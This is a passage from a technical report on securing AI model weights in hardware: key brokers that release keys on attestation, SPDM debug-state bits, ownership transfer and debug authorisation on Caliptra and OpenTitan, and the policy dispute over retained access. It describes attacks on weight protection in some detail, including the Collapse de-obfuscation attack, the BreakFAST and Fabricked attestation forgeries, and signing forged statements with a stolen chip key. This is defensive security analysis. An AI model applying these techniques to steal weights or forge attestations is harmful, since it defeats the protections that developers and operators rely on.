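Without the seven known weights, the search grows to as many as 2^44 guesses per weight. An attacker could reduce the work by stealing only a fine-tuned addition to a public model, but the 550-megabyte addition calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model contains about 275 million numbers and would still take up to 5 × 10^21 guesses. The attacker would also have to hold part of the calculation constant, which is difficult in a language model because users choose the input words but not the numbers inside the model.

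Metal shielding would stop the attack from a distance. It helps less against someone who can open the machine, in which case designers would have to randomise the calculation or the order of its steps. For now, these results matter more for small models in devices that an attacker can buy than for large models in data centres.

### Scattering the weights in memory

A developer whose rented GPU doesn't encrypt HBM can still make the memory's contents harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues' CloakLM software limits spare traffic on the PCIe link, shuffles the order of the weights within and between layers, and moves them to scattered pages of HBM. The serving program keeps a map so it can use the weights as before. Jain and colleagues report nearly normal speed on Llama and Qwen models.

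CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights remain readable, and anyone who obtains the map can put them back in order. CloakLM also offers no protection against an attacker who controls the host's operating system or the layer beneath it. It therefore doesn't protect against many of the operator's administrators, whom a developer on rented hardware has most reason to fear.

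Even without the map, the number of possible orders overstates the difficulty of restoring the right one. A 140-gigabyte model divided into two-megabyte pages has 70,000 pages, too many to try every arrangement, but an attacker doesn't have to if the victim fine-tuned a public model. Most of the fine-tuned weights will be close to the originals, so the attacker could match each captured page to the most similar part of the public model. Shuffling within layers makes this harder, though probably not impossible. CloakLM is most useful against someone who gets a brief or partial capture, and adding it takes few resources.

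### Disguising weights on phones and other devices

Another approach disguises the weights. A phone's protected processor area is too small and slow to run a language model, so the phone does the large multiplications on its ordinary GPU using disguised weights. The protected area then corrects the result.

Suppose that the layer should compute XW, where X is the input and W the weights. The protected area can reorder the columns of W with a permutation Π and multiply each column by a secret number from a diagonal matrix D. The GPU receives V = WΠD and returns XV, and the protected area calculates

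XW = (XV)D⁻¹Π⁻¹.

This correction is quick because it only divides and reorders columns.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) shows why scaling and permuting the columns of a weight matrix fails to disguise them. Multiplying the column (2, 1) by 3 gives (6, 3), which points in the same direction. If the public base model has a column (2.1, 0.9), an attacker can match the two by their similar directions, wherever the permutation has put the scaled column. Some schemes also add numbers to the weights, but they either change few entries or confine the changes to a small set of directions, so an attacker can still match the columns using the rest.

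The Collapse attack aligns several disguised copies with one another, removes most of the added numbers, and fine-tunes the result using less than one per cent as much data as the original training set. It produced close imitations of models protected by several published methods, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Changing the disguise regularly, a standard precaution, gives the attacker more copies to compare.

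A disguise made of completely random numbers would hide the weights, but correcting the result would take as much work as the original multiplication. To save that work, the designer has to give the disguise some structure, which an attacker can exploit.

Zhou and colleagues propose two further transformations that mix rows and columns. These reduced the imitation's accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve by only querying the model. They tested the transformations only against the existing version of Collapse and don't claim that the transformations are secure in general. The attack also depends on knowing the public base model, so the results are weaker evidence about models trained from scratch. They did not test CloakLM, which hides where weights are without changing their values.

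### Weights built into the chip

A designer can avoid moving weights by making them part of the circuit. In mask ROM, the pattern of connections printed during manufacture determines each bit. The start-up Taalas designs AI chips around this idea. Such a chip doesn't receive its weights from a host or read them from external memory, so an interposer couldn't be used to copy them.

The same permanence rules out most of the controls described so far. The chip uses no key that the maker could change. The maker also can't erase the weights when it retires the chip, so disposing of it securely means physically destroying it. Someone who steals a working chip can run the model without copying anything.

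Manufacturing also becomes more sensitive, because the chip already contains the model while the factory has every test port open. The foundry needs the layout, which contains the weights. Any test mode that reads the ROM would have to report only whether the contents are correct.

A well-equipped laboratory could read the weights from a finished chip with the layer-by-layer imaging that Lee and colleagues describe. Every chip of the same model carries the same weights, so an attacker needs to read only one. The designer could encrypt the ROM, but the chip would then have to decrypt each weight before using it, losing much of the advantage of storing the weights beside the arithmetic circuits.

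In-memory computing with non-volatile cells raises similar problems. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. Applying a voltage V produces a current GV, and currents from cells on the same wire add up, so the memory itself calculates

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

For this to work, the cells must hold usable weights, which rules out ordinary encryption. They also keep those weights when the power is off. Unlike mask ROM, many such cells can be rewritten, so an operator can erase the model before sending a chip for repair. However, the operator can't erase the model from a stolen chip if the thief keeps it disconnected.

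## Releasing the key only to hardware that proves its condition

A developer who sends encrypted weights to someone else's server must eventually send the key too. A key broker service holds the key and releases it only to a machine whose attestation passes a set of checks. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this arrangement for the company's data-centre GPUs. The model runs in a small virtual machine under confidential computing, and the weights stay encrypted until the key arrives inside that virtual machine.

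### The exchange, step by step

The order below follows the account in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*:

1. The workload, meaning the protected program that will run the model, asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The broker replies with a nonce.
2. The workload creates a transport key, a pair of keys for receiving the secret. The private half stays in protected memory.
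3. The processor signs a statement that covers the challenge, the public half of the transport key and a measurement of the workload, which is a hash of its code and settings.
4. If the developer requires it, the accelerator also signs a statement about its firmware and configuration.
5. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statements are fresh. It also compares the measurements with the values the developer has approved.
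6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the public transport key and sends it. Only that workload can decrypt it.

The weights don't pass through the broker. A 140-gigabyte file can come from any storage service, because it is useless without the 32-byte key.

A processor's statement typically has a small field that the workload can fill. If n is the challenge and T the public transport key, the workload can put in

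h = H(n ‖ T),

where H is a hash function. The broker knows n, receives T with the statement and recomputes h. A host that swapped T for a key of its own would produce a different hash, and it can't alter the signed one.

The accelerator usually sends its evidence to software on its own server, which forwards it to the broker. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024), the evidence normally reaches the remote verifier unmodified, but for some measurements a local component first converts the evidence and completes the exchange itself. The broker must then trust that component as well as the accelerator.

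Someone also has to supply the approved measurements, called reference values. The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for publishing them, lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers. Each firmware update changes the hash, so the supplier has to publish the new value before operators install the update. Otherwise the broker will refuse to give healthy machines the key.

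### The release rule as one condition

The broker should release the key only if

C AND S AND (NOT R) AND F AND M AND D AND T AND L

is true. Leaving out any term lets in a different attack:

| Term | What must be true | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| C | The certificates lead to a chip maker the developer trusts | Invent a chip and sign for it |
| S | The signatures are valid | Edit a genuine chip's measurements |
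| R (must be false) | Someone has revoked the key or the firmware | Use a key that everyone knows is stolen |
| F | The statement covers this broker's unused challenge | Replay a statement from before a change of firmware |
| M | The measurements match the reference values | Run a program that copies the weights out |
| D | Debugging is closed | Run the approved program and read its memory through a port |
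| T | The signature covers the transport key | Substitute another key and receive the secret |
| L | The accelerator's statement comes from the one this workload uses | Show a protected GPU's statement and use an unprotected one |

The key-release policy needs a separate condition for debug state because opening a debug port doesn't change the firmware, so a chip being debugged can have the same hashes as a locked one.

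The last term is hard to check because a fresh signature doesn't show which machine the GPU is in. The host can forward the challenge to a GPU in another building, which can sign it. The workload can set up an encrypted session with its own GPU and confirm that this GPU holds the certificate in the statement. But the broker then relies on the workload to do this correctly, and the processor's statement is the only evidence that the workload can be trusted. That is why Chuang and colleagues, with a stolen Intel key, could pass off another computer's GPU statement as their own.

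A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Nvidia lists vulnerabilities in the application among the risks that its architecture doesn't cover. For example, if the approved program writes full crash dumps to disk, the device can meet every condition in the rule and still leak the weights.

### How SPDM describes debugging

Many server components report their measurements through SPDM, a protocol from the industry standards group DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, gives each measurement an index and reserves index 0xFE for the "device mode". This entry has four four-byte fields, two for the device's stage of life and two for debugging.

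The debugging state has five defined bits:

| Bit | Meaning when set | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-invasive debugging is active | Ending the session |
| 1 | Invasive debugging is active | Ending the session |
| 2 | Non-invasive debugging has been active since the last reset | A reset |
| 3 | Invasive debugging has been active since the last reset | A reset |
| 4 | Invasive debugging has been active at least once since manufacture | Nothing |

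Invasive debugging usually means halting a processor or changing its contents. Non-invasive debugging only observes the processor, for instance through a trace, but a trace can still capture the key that decrypts the weights.

Suppose that an engineer halts a chip for the first time since it left the factory. The five bits, from 4 down to 0, then read 11010. They change to 11000 when the session ends and to 10000 after a reset. A chip that nobody has debugged reads 00000, but so does a chip that can't detect debugging at all. The other debugging field resolves this by listing which of the five states the device is able to report. The broker should therefore check

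D = (capabilities AND mask = mask) AND (state AND mask = 0),

where the mask has a 1 for each bit the developer cares about.

A mask of 11111 would be expensive because it would exclude every accelerator that an engineer has halted in the field. A mask of 01111 accepts a repaired chip after a restart. The main danger is that someone may have copied the chip's identity key during the repair. A developer could reasonably use 01111 for chips that clear their secrets before opening a debug port, as Caliptra does, and 11111 for chips that don't.

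The lifecycle fields distinguish manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return to the maker, and decommissioning. The broker should accept only normal operation. It should refuse even recovery, because Plin read the RP2350's secret in that mode.

The host relays these messages, so the broker also has to check how the host requested them. DMTF lets a device answer several requests without signing and then sign the whole log at the end. With minor exceptions, any other kind of message in between empties the log, so the final signature doesn't cover the earlier answers. A dishonest host could empty the log this way and change the debug bits in an earlier answer, so the broker must check that the signed log includes index 0xFE.

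The requester can also ask for the values that will apply after a pending update. A host could use this option to present the hash of secure firmware without installing it, while the old firmware was still running. The signed log includes the request, so the broker can see that the option was used and reject the response. The final response also has a two-bit field that reports changes during the exchange. A value of 10 means that the device detected no change in its earlier answers, 01 means that it did, and 00 in a signed response means that it doesn't detect such changes.

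### Debug tokens on a network card

DMTF reserves index 0xFE but doesn't require devices to support it. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements*, which covers one of the company's network cards, has no entry at that index and instead reports debugging in a dedicated entry at index 14.

Engineers debug the card by applying signed tokens. Entry 14 has two bits for each of three kinds of token: a customer-support token, a token for debugging firmware, and one that Nvidia calls FRC. The first bit shows whether anyone has applied the token since the last reset, and the second shows whether it is in use. For example, the entry reads 3 while a customer-support token is in use, and 1 if the token is no longer in use but the card hasn't been reset.

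Nvidia's published reference file lists this entry with all bits clear, so a broker that compares each measurement with the file will reject a card being debugged without needing a special rule. But a broker that looks only for DMTF's standard entry will find nothing, and its programmer must make it treat the missing entry as a failure.

Entry 14 also has no equivalent of DMTF's permanent bit. If someone debugs the card and restarts it, the entry reads the same as on a card that has never been debugged. Entry 50 holds further details of the debug token, including a nonce and the card's identifier. These differ from card to card, which is presumably why Nvidia leaves the entry out of the reference file. The file also omits two hashes of the hardware configuration, so a broker that checks only the listed entries would miss a change to that configuration.

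A network card is worth attesting because it can reach memory through DMA. Nvidia's GPUs may report their debug status differently, so a developer should ask for their measurement list before writing a release rule.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of release rule. A model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. Help Net Security says the standard is intended for companies that fine-tune open models on their own data, and for AI laboratories whose customers insist on running models on their own infrastructure. Until now, these builders have had contracts but no technical means of enforcing them.

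The release consists of a preview specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite of 91 cases at four levels. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help a user confirm that nobody has altered the kit, but they are not evidence that the design is secure.

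Someone who downloads the kit gets much weaker evidence than OPAQUE's own run. The quick-start example runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key. The 91 cases use artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing them shows that the code applies the protocol's logic correctly, such as refusing a statement with a stale challenge, but not that a particular server's statements are true. A builder has to test that on the machine it plans to use.

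### Sending the key directly to the accelerator

In these designs, the key goes to the protected virtual machine on the main processor, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU. A flaw in the processor, its security firmware, the software in the virtual machine or the GPU can therefore expose the weights.

*Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), a technical disclosure without named authors, proposes a design that requires trust only in the accelerator and its firmware, not in the host. The accelerator holds its own secrets, exchanges keys directly with the remote party and decrypts the model itself. It then locks the memory so that the host can't read the decrypted model.

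This would simplify the release rule. The broker would check one chip instead of two, and it wouldn't need to establish which GPU is attached, because the chip that signs would also receive the key. This would also avoid the weakness in Tesla's Hardware 4, where the key for the weights is briefly unencrypted in an ordinary processor's memory.

This design relies more heavily on the accelerator's own debug locks, because an open port on the accelerator could now expose the key as well as the weights, and no other chip could report the problem. The accelerator also needs a root of trust that can hold keys, and enough decryption circuitry to load a large model in reasonable time. The disclosure's abstract reports no working chip and no measurements, so it is evidence only that the design is conceivable.

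### Forged statements from AMD processors

Two attacks from ETH Zurich in 2026 show why a developer might want to exclude the host. Both use only software and target SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines on AMD's server processors. SEV-SNP depends on a security co-processor that sets up the protection and signs the attestations.

*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used the co-processor as a confused deputy. The attacker controls the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, which AMD's threat model treats as hostile. The co-processor is allowed to write to the chip's most sensitive settings, which are off limits to the hypervisor. One of the chip's components positions a one-megabyte window onto those settings, and another passes reads and writes through it.

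The attacker alters the chip's internal routing so that an ordinary memory write by the co-processor reaches the first component and moves the window. A second redirected access then goes through the window to the chosen setting, with the co-processor's full privileges. The researchers used this to switch off the filter that blocks other devices from a protected machine's memory. They could forge attestations and turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that its owner had started in production mode. Both attacks worked every time on the two processors they tested, an EPYC 9334 and an EPYC 9135.

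Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe the other attack in *Fabricked*. Their attacker also controls the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD likewise treats as untrusted. During start-up, the co-processor fills in a table of the security attributes of each four-kilobyte page of memory. The attacker diverts those writes so that they never reach the table, and the hypervisor can then read and change protected memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that this attack also succeeds every time.

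Schlüter and colleagues state that none of SEV-SNP's mechanisms detects the change to debug mode. The broker's debug requirement can then appear to be met while the host reads the workload's memory. Adding another debug field to the statement would not help, because the attacker can forge the statement.

AMD accepted that BreakFAST was within its threat model, unlike the memory-bus attacks it had declined to address, and issued an advisory. Once a fix is installed, the broker can require the corrected firmware version. AMD derives each signing key from a chip secret and the firmware version, so old firmware can't sign as if it were new. This protection fails if the attacker has that secret, as in the 2026 attack on EPYC Milan processors, because the attacker can presumably compute the key for any version.

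### When the signing key is stolen

The ETH Zurich attacks need a vulnerable machine for each forgery, but a thief who has extracted a chip's signing key, for instance over the memory bus, no longer needs the chip. The thief takes the broker's challenge, adds the approved measurements, clears the debug bits, inserts a transport key and signs. Because the certificates are genuine and the signature is valid, the processor's statement passes every check except possibly revocation, which fails only if somebody has already reported the theft. Help Net Security identifies this as a sharp limit of the Weight Custody Manifest, and OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem.

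Several other controls reduce the risk, but each leaves a way in:

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Later requests with a known stolen key | The first request, and everything released before the report |
| Accepting only registered chips | Requests with keys from chips elsewhere | A key from a registered chip |
| Physical custody | Probes and altered memory modules | Software attacks, and staff with access |
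| Location evidence | Some requests from far away | A thief nearby, or one who signs faster than the chip |

Revocation is slow because the thief may own the chip and has no reason to report anything. The thief needs only one successful request, since the weights' key works for as long as the encrypted file exists. The broker can look for signs of a copied key, such as two simultaneous requests from one chip identity on different networks. But if a flaw exposes the keys of a whole product line, revoking them all would also shut out the line's honest customers.

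A register of accepted chips reduces the number of chips whose keys are worth stealing. If a maker has sold a million processors and the developer accepts 10,000 of them, a key from a randomly chosen chip has a 1 per cent chance of being useful. A thief who knows where the model runs can target one of the 10,000, so the register works best alongside guards and locked racks.

The guards also have to cover deliveries and maintenance. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke describes how brief physical access to the memory modules let a software attacker forge SEV-SNP attestations. The attacker made two addresses refer to the same memory, which got around the rule against writing to protected data. A few minutes of access before the server enters service could therefore undermine attestations it signs much later.

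The broker can use the time a reply takes as evidence of location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the request came from at most 150 kilometres away. But the broker must also allow time for the chip to sign. If it allows another ten milliseconds and the thief's faster computer signs in 0.1, the thief gains 9.9 milliseconds of travel time and could be about 1,600 kilometres away. Even a perfect measurement would show only that someone near the data centre has the key. To show that the chip itself is inside, the developer could require a second signature from a separate device that the operator guards in the data centre.

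### Withdrawing permission after the weights have loaded

OPAQUE's standard lets a builder withdraw access if conditions change. Withdrawal stops the broker from releasing the key again, but a machine that already has the key keeps the decrypted weights in its accelerator's memory and runs the model until someone stops it. After a restart, the workload must request the key again, and the broker refuses. This works only if the workload never saved the key, so the developer should check that the software doesn't save it before approving the software.

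A lease shortens the delay by requiring the workload to repeat the attestation at fixed intervals. If the broker doesn't renew the lease, the workload erases the key and the weights. With a one-hour interval, the weights remain for at most an hour after withdrawal, and for half an hour on average if the withdrawal comes at a random moment. A fleet of 10,000 servers would send the broker about three requests a second. The lease also adds a risk of outages, because a broker that is offline for more than an hour stops every model that depends on it.

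The operator can't alter the approved software without changing its measurement, but it can pause the virtual machine or change the host's clock. The workload therefore has to time the lease with a hardware timer that the host can't control, and check that timer before answering any request. Trusted firmware on the accelerator should do the erasing if the workload crashes.

Renewal also detects debugging that began after the first check. SPDM's bits for the current reset cycle stay set after a debug session ends, so the next attestation shows that someone opened a port, even if it has since closed. Resetting the accelerator would clear those bits but not the permanent one. The engineer may still have copied the weights before the next attestation.

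Neither a withdrawal nor an expired lease affects a thief who has the encrypted file and its key. Re-encrypting the model with a new key protects only future copies, because the old key still opens the old file.

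## Dividing authority between chip maker, operator and model developer

A key broker can withhold weights from a chip with an open debug port, but someone still has to decide when to open the port. The chip maker wants to examine failed chips with their registers and memory intact. The operator wants the machine back in service quickly and wants no outsider to have access without its knowledge. The model developer wants nobody to read the weights and loses little if one machine stays broken.

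Giving the chip maker, operator or model developer sole control over unlocking chips exposes the other two. A maker that can unlock chips on its own could read a developer's weights on an operator's premises. An operator with that power could copy the weights it is renting, and a developer with a veto could block repairs to the operator's machine.

### Firmware that needs two signatures

Firmware can often read an accelerator's memory without any debug port, so controlling firmware matters as much as controlling debugging. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines a device's firmware owner as whoever controls which firmware it may run. This owner need not be the party that bought the device or the one that houses it.

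CHIPS Alliance requires both the maker and the owner, normally the operator, to sign Caliptra's firmware. The boot ROM verifies both signatures at start-up, and the firmware then checks the accelerator's other firmware against a signed list. So even if the maker's signing key leaks or a government pressures the maker, the operator's chips won't accept an update that copies out weights unless the operator signs it too.

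The owner's public keys arrive inside the firmware image, and the ROM compares them with a hash in the fuses. If that fuse field is blank, the ROM skips the comparison and accepts whatever owner key comes with the image. However, the chip includes the owner key's hash in its attestation certificate, so a key broker can require the operator's hash before it releases the key for the weights.

Fusing the hash closes the gap but makes the chip hard to resell. The hash covers a list of keys. An owner can switch between the keys on its list, but a buyer can't substitute its own list, so the seller would have to sign every later firmware update. CHIPS Alliance's main specification allows fusing the hash in the field, but its provisioning guide assigns this step to the Manuf state, when the maker may not yet know who the first owner will be.

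### Transferring ownership

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has a specification for changing a device's owner without burning the owner's keys into fuses. Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia wrote it. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes work to add the specification to Caliptra.

Each owner has two key pairs. The code key signs firmware, on top of any signature from the maker, and the locking key authorises changes of ownership. A device can be in four states:

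| State | Owner's keys on the device | After a power cycle | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | None | No change | Anyone who can send it commands |
| Volatile | Code key, in temporary memory | Uninitialised | Anyone who can cut the power |
| Locked | Code key and locking key | No change | Holder of the locking key |
| Disabled | Locking key only | No change | Holder of the locking key |

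An uninitialised device accepts the first owner key it receives, without the maker's approval. Hillier and Zhang chose this design because authorising every handover between seller and buyer would be too cumbersome for large data centres. But someone who intercepts a delivery can lock the device with their own key before the buyer does, so the buyer should check the device's state on arrival.

To unlock a device, the owner signs a challenge from it. The owner decides in advance whether that challenge will be a random number, the device's fixed identifier or a constant value. A constant lets the owner prepare one signature for emergencies, but anyone who copies that signature can reuse it. If every device in a fleet has the same constant and locking key, one copied signature unlocks them all.

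Owners also lose keys, or return broken devices without unlocking them. The specification therefore gives the maker a repair override that removes the owner's keys without the owner's approval. In Caliptra's version, according to CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, the chip checks the maker's public keys against a hash in its fuses and then issues a random 48-byte challenge. The override doesn't open a debug port, but afterwards the maker can run firmware that the former owner never signed. A maker may let owners disable the override when they install a locking key, but if an owner does so and then loses that key, nobody can recover the device.

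OpenTitan relies more on the seller. As *Ownership Transfer* describes, the current owner erases its secrets and then signs a request to unlock ownership. Until a new owner takes over, the chip attests that it is unlocked and derives different keys, so nobody can pass it off as the seller's working chip. The seller can unlock the chip for any buyer or only for one it has endorsed. Owning, activating and unlocking use separate keys, so a company can keep the unlocking key offline.

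A second-hand buyer may inherit some of the seller's choices. An older version of OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* lets a key carry restrictions that a later transfer can't remove. On Caliptra, the first owner may have used up the field entropy fuses. The chip's identity still works, but the buyer can't renew its protection against a factory that kept a copy of the device secret. Hillier and Zhang's design instead resets the owner's minimum firmware version to the maker's baseline at each transfer, so a device may again accept old firmware that the seller had blocked.

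The two owner keys could also divide control between an operator and a model developer. Hillier and Zhang suggest giving a tenant the code key while the device's owner keeps the locking key. A developer as tenant could then approve the firmware that runs beside its weights, and the operator could still take the machine back. Hillier and Zhang describe this use as still under discussion.

### Requiring several parties to agree

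Debugging needs a different rule from firmware, because the developer has a reason to object only while its weights are in the machine. A workable rule is

open = M AND O AND (D OR E),

where M is the maker's approval, O the operator's, D the developer's, and E means that the accelerator has erased the weights. Once E is true, the repair can go ahead without the developer. That saves time and prevents a developer that has gone out of business from blocking repairs for good. If each party has a 90 per cent chance of replying within a day, independently of the others, three approvals arrive in time 73 per cent of the time and two arrive 81 per cent of the time.

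The approval rule can vary by debug level because Caliptra checks each level against its own pair of keys. The chip maker's field engineers might hold the keys for the level that exposes error codes and temperatures, which reveal no weights. A level that opens the scan chains would need joint approval.

A maker has several ways to enforce joint approval on existing designs. With Caliptra's pair of debug signatures, for example, the maker could hold one private key and the operator the other. This works only if the maker knows who the operator will be before burning the key hash, and it stops working when the operator sells the chip.

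Threshold signing is more flexible. Each party holds a share of one private key, and together they produce an ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place. The chip needs no changes, and the parties can replace the shares without replacing the key. Threshold methods for ECC are well established, but those for ML-DSA are newer, so a maker might at first use threshold signing only for the ECC half.

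The debug pin also gives the operator a veto, but only while the operator controls the board. A thief who takes the accelerator can raise the pin, and so can an attacker who has compromised a BMC connected to the pin.

### A failed accelerator in a customer's building

Suppose that a hospital runs an accelerator in its own building, using weights that a developer releases through a key broker. After a few hours of work, the accelerator begins to return wrong results. It contains Caliptra, and its designer has added a circuit that overwrites the weights before any port that could reach them opens. The repair could go as follows:

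| Step | Who approves it | What it erases | What the engineer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | Hospital | Nothing | Error codes and temperatures |
| Clear the model and sign a statement saying so | Hospital | Weights, their key and intermediate results | Nothing more |
| Restart with the debug pin high | Hospital | Device secret and field entropy, from registers only | Nothing more |
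| Unlock the scan chains | Maker and hospital | Accelerator memory, a second time | Registers and test results |
| Cut the power and restart with the pin low | Hospital | Test data and debug permissions | Nothing |
| Reload the model | Developer, through the broker | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer who wants signed proof of erasure has to get it before the chip restarts with the pin high, because the chip can't sign with its normal identity during debugging. Trusted firmware overwrites the memory, then the chip signs a statement that includes the developer's nonce. The maker's signing service can request this statement before approving the unlock.

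If the accelerator is too damaged to sign anything, the hospital can disconnect it from power until the HBM contents fade. The developer then has to trust the hospital to wait long enough. The clearing circuit is the developer's best protection against a maker and an operator that collude, since they could skip every other weight-protecting step in the table.

With the ports open, the engineer can load test patterns, run the chip one clock cycle at a time and find a defective block. The engineer can't see the weights, the hospital's data or what the registers held when the fault occurred. During debugging, CHIPS Alliance's design also puts a debug flag in the chip's attestation certificate, so the broker should refuse any request for the key to the weights.

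Some faults may appear only with the developer's model. The developer can then supply random weights in layers of the same shapes, which would produce similar memory traffic and heat. If the fault depends on the real values, the developer must either let the engineer work with the real weights, perhaps with the developer's staff present, or let the maker replace the accelerator without finding the cause.

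The maker may also ask for the chip back. First, the hospital removes its ownership lock or the maker overrides it. The maker then moves the chip to the RMA (return) state, which ends its service. The hospital should keep the server's disks, since they may hold its records and the encrypted model.

### Debug keys that a new owner can't replace

Ownership transfer changes who approves firmware, but it doesn't change Caliptra's debug keys. Hillier and Zhang mention debug authorisation only as a possible extension.

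The reference fuse map for version 2.1.1 of the Caliptra subsystem, in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, has eight 48-byte hashes for debug keys. The guide tells the maker to write all eight in the Manuf state and then lock their partition, so the hashes can't be changed afterwards. A separate partition has 51 revocation fields, three for the owner's firmware keys and three for each of the maker's 16 firmware keys, but none for debug keys.

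A later owner therefore has to accept whichever debug keys the factory installed. This is a particular problem if the first operator received its own debug key from the maker, because that operator could still sign unlocks after selling the chip. To use those unlocks, it would also need someone at the buyer's site to raise the debug pin, or remote control of a BMC that can raise it.

The limit is part of the reference design, but it may not apply to every chip based on that design, because CHIPS Alliance allows makers to expand the fuse map. One alternative is the way OpenTitan manages the chip creator's own keys. According to OpenTitan, each key slot can go from blank to enabled to disabled, and the partition that records these changes stays unlocked in the field. Start-up firmware has to block the owner's software from writing to that partition, because malicious code could otherwise disable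 the keys.

For chips already in use, the most practical remedy is a signing service that requires the current owner's consent. The maker keeps a register of owners' public keys, which seller and buyer update at each sale. When the service receives a debug challenge, it looks up the chip's identifier and signs only if the registered owner has signed the same challenge. But the chip checks only the service's signature, so a thief with the service's private signing key, or a maker acting under a court order, could still unlock debug access without the owner's consent.

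A designer could build a stronger remedy into a new chip by reserving spare slots for replacement debug-key hashes. Caliptra's map includes 16 fields of 32 bytes each that the maker can write in production with its own non-secret data. Each hash needs two fields, so 14 fields could hold seven new hashes, leaving two for revocation bits and other uses. CHIPS Alliance specifies that the management processor copies the debug-key hashes into registers, and the processor's boot code could skip revoked hashes and load the replacements during that step.

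The designer would have to write that code before manufacture and decide who may fill a slot. If the owner could add a key alone, the owner could later open the port while a developer's weights were on the chip. If only the maker could add keys, the owner would still depend largely on the maker. Requiring signatures from both avoids these problems. The clearing circuit should still run whichever key opens the port.

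The maker can also give up debug access by sealing the key slots empty, for some or all debug levels. For example, it could install a key for the level that reports error codes and temperatures, and seal the slots for the scan chains and processors empty. If it also moves the chip to the ProdEnd state, which rules out RMA, it has to diagnose failures from what the remaining level reports.

### The dispute over retained access

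Governments have also taken up this question, as a concern about backdoors and remote control. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

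Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a control built permanently into hardware gives attackers a single target. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He didn't object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

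Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, mainly to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The bill as introduced would require that, within 180 days of its becoming law, exported chips have a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The bill may change, so a chip maker should check its current text and status before designing for it.

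Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of access as one. They carry different risks if someone steals the key behind them:

| Mechanism | What the chip does | What a stolen key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Signs a reply to a challenge | Faking the location of the chip whose key it is |
| Remote shutdown | Obeys an outside command to stop | Stopping every chip that trusts the key |
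| Signed debugging | Opens a port to its internal state | Reading whatever the chip holds, usually with physical access |

Reber's argument applies most clearly to remote shutdown, where one stolen key could halt hospitals and data centres at once. It is weaker against a location check that only answers challenges and can't change how the chip works. But the check still reveals the location of a customer's equipment to an outside party, and a government could later demand that the maker add a shutdown command to it.

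Signed debugging is also a form of retained access. It differs from a backdoor if the maker documents it, the operator has to take part and attestation reveals its use. Caliptra's published design meets those conditions when the operator controls the pin. But neither a published design nor a maker's denial can prove that a particular chip has no extra port. An outside laboratory would have to compare the finished silicon with the design, which is slow and expensive for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

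Operators and independent repairers object to the maker's control because a company that buys a used accelerator may have no contract with the maker, and can't debug its own property if the maker declines to sign a debug authorization. Model developers object to giving owners full access, since an owner who could open the chip unnoticed could copy any weights sent to it.

A design could satisfy both the owner and the model developers by letting the owner open every port after the chip has erased its secrets and the weights. The owner could then repair or repurpose the hardware. The chip would permanently record the change in its attestation, so each developer could decide whether to trust it with a model again. This wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to control where chips run, because an owner with full access could probably disable the location check.

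## Running the same hardware at many operators and for many tenants

A company that runs accelerators only in its own buildings can rely on protections that the chip doesn't provide. Guards and locked racks keep strangers away from the debug pins. The company chooses its technicians and can check their backgrounds. It can keep the BMCs and DPUs on a private network with no route from outside. When an accelerator fails, the company's engineers can examine it in-house, so a part that may still hold secrets never leaves the company.

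The company also knows where all its chips are and can update their firmware on its own schedule. If it never sells a chip, it doesn't have to deal with a previous owner's keys. These advantages no longer apply when an accelerator goes to another organisation, which may have weaker protections or a reason to get around them.

### Accelerators and models that leave their makers' sites

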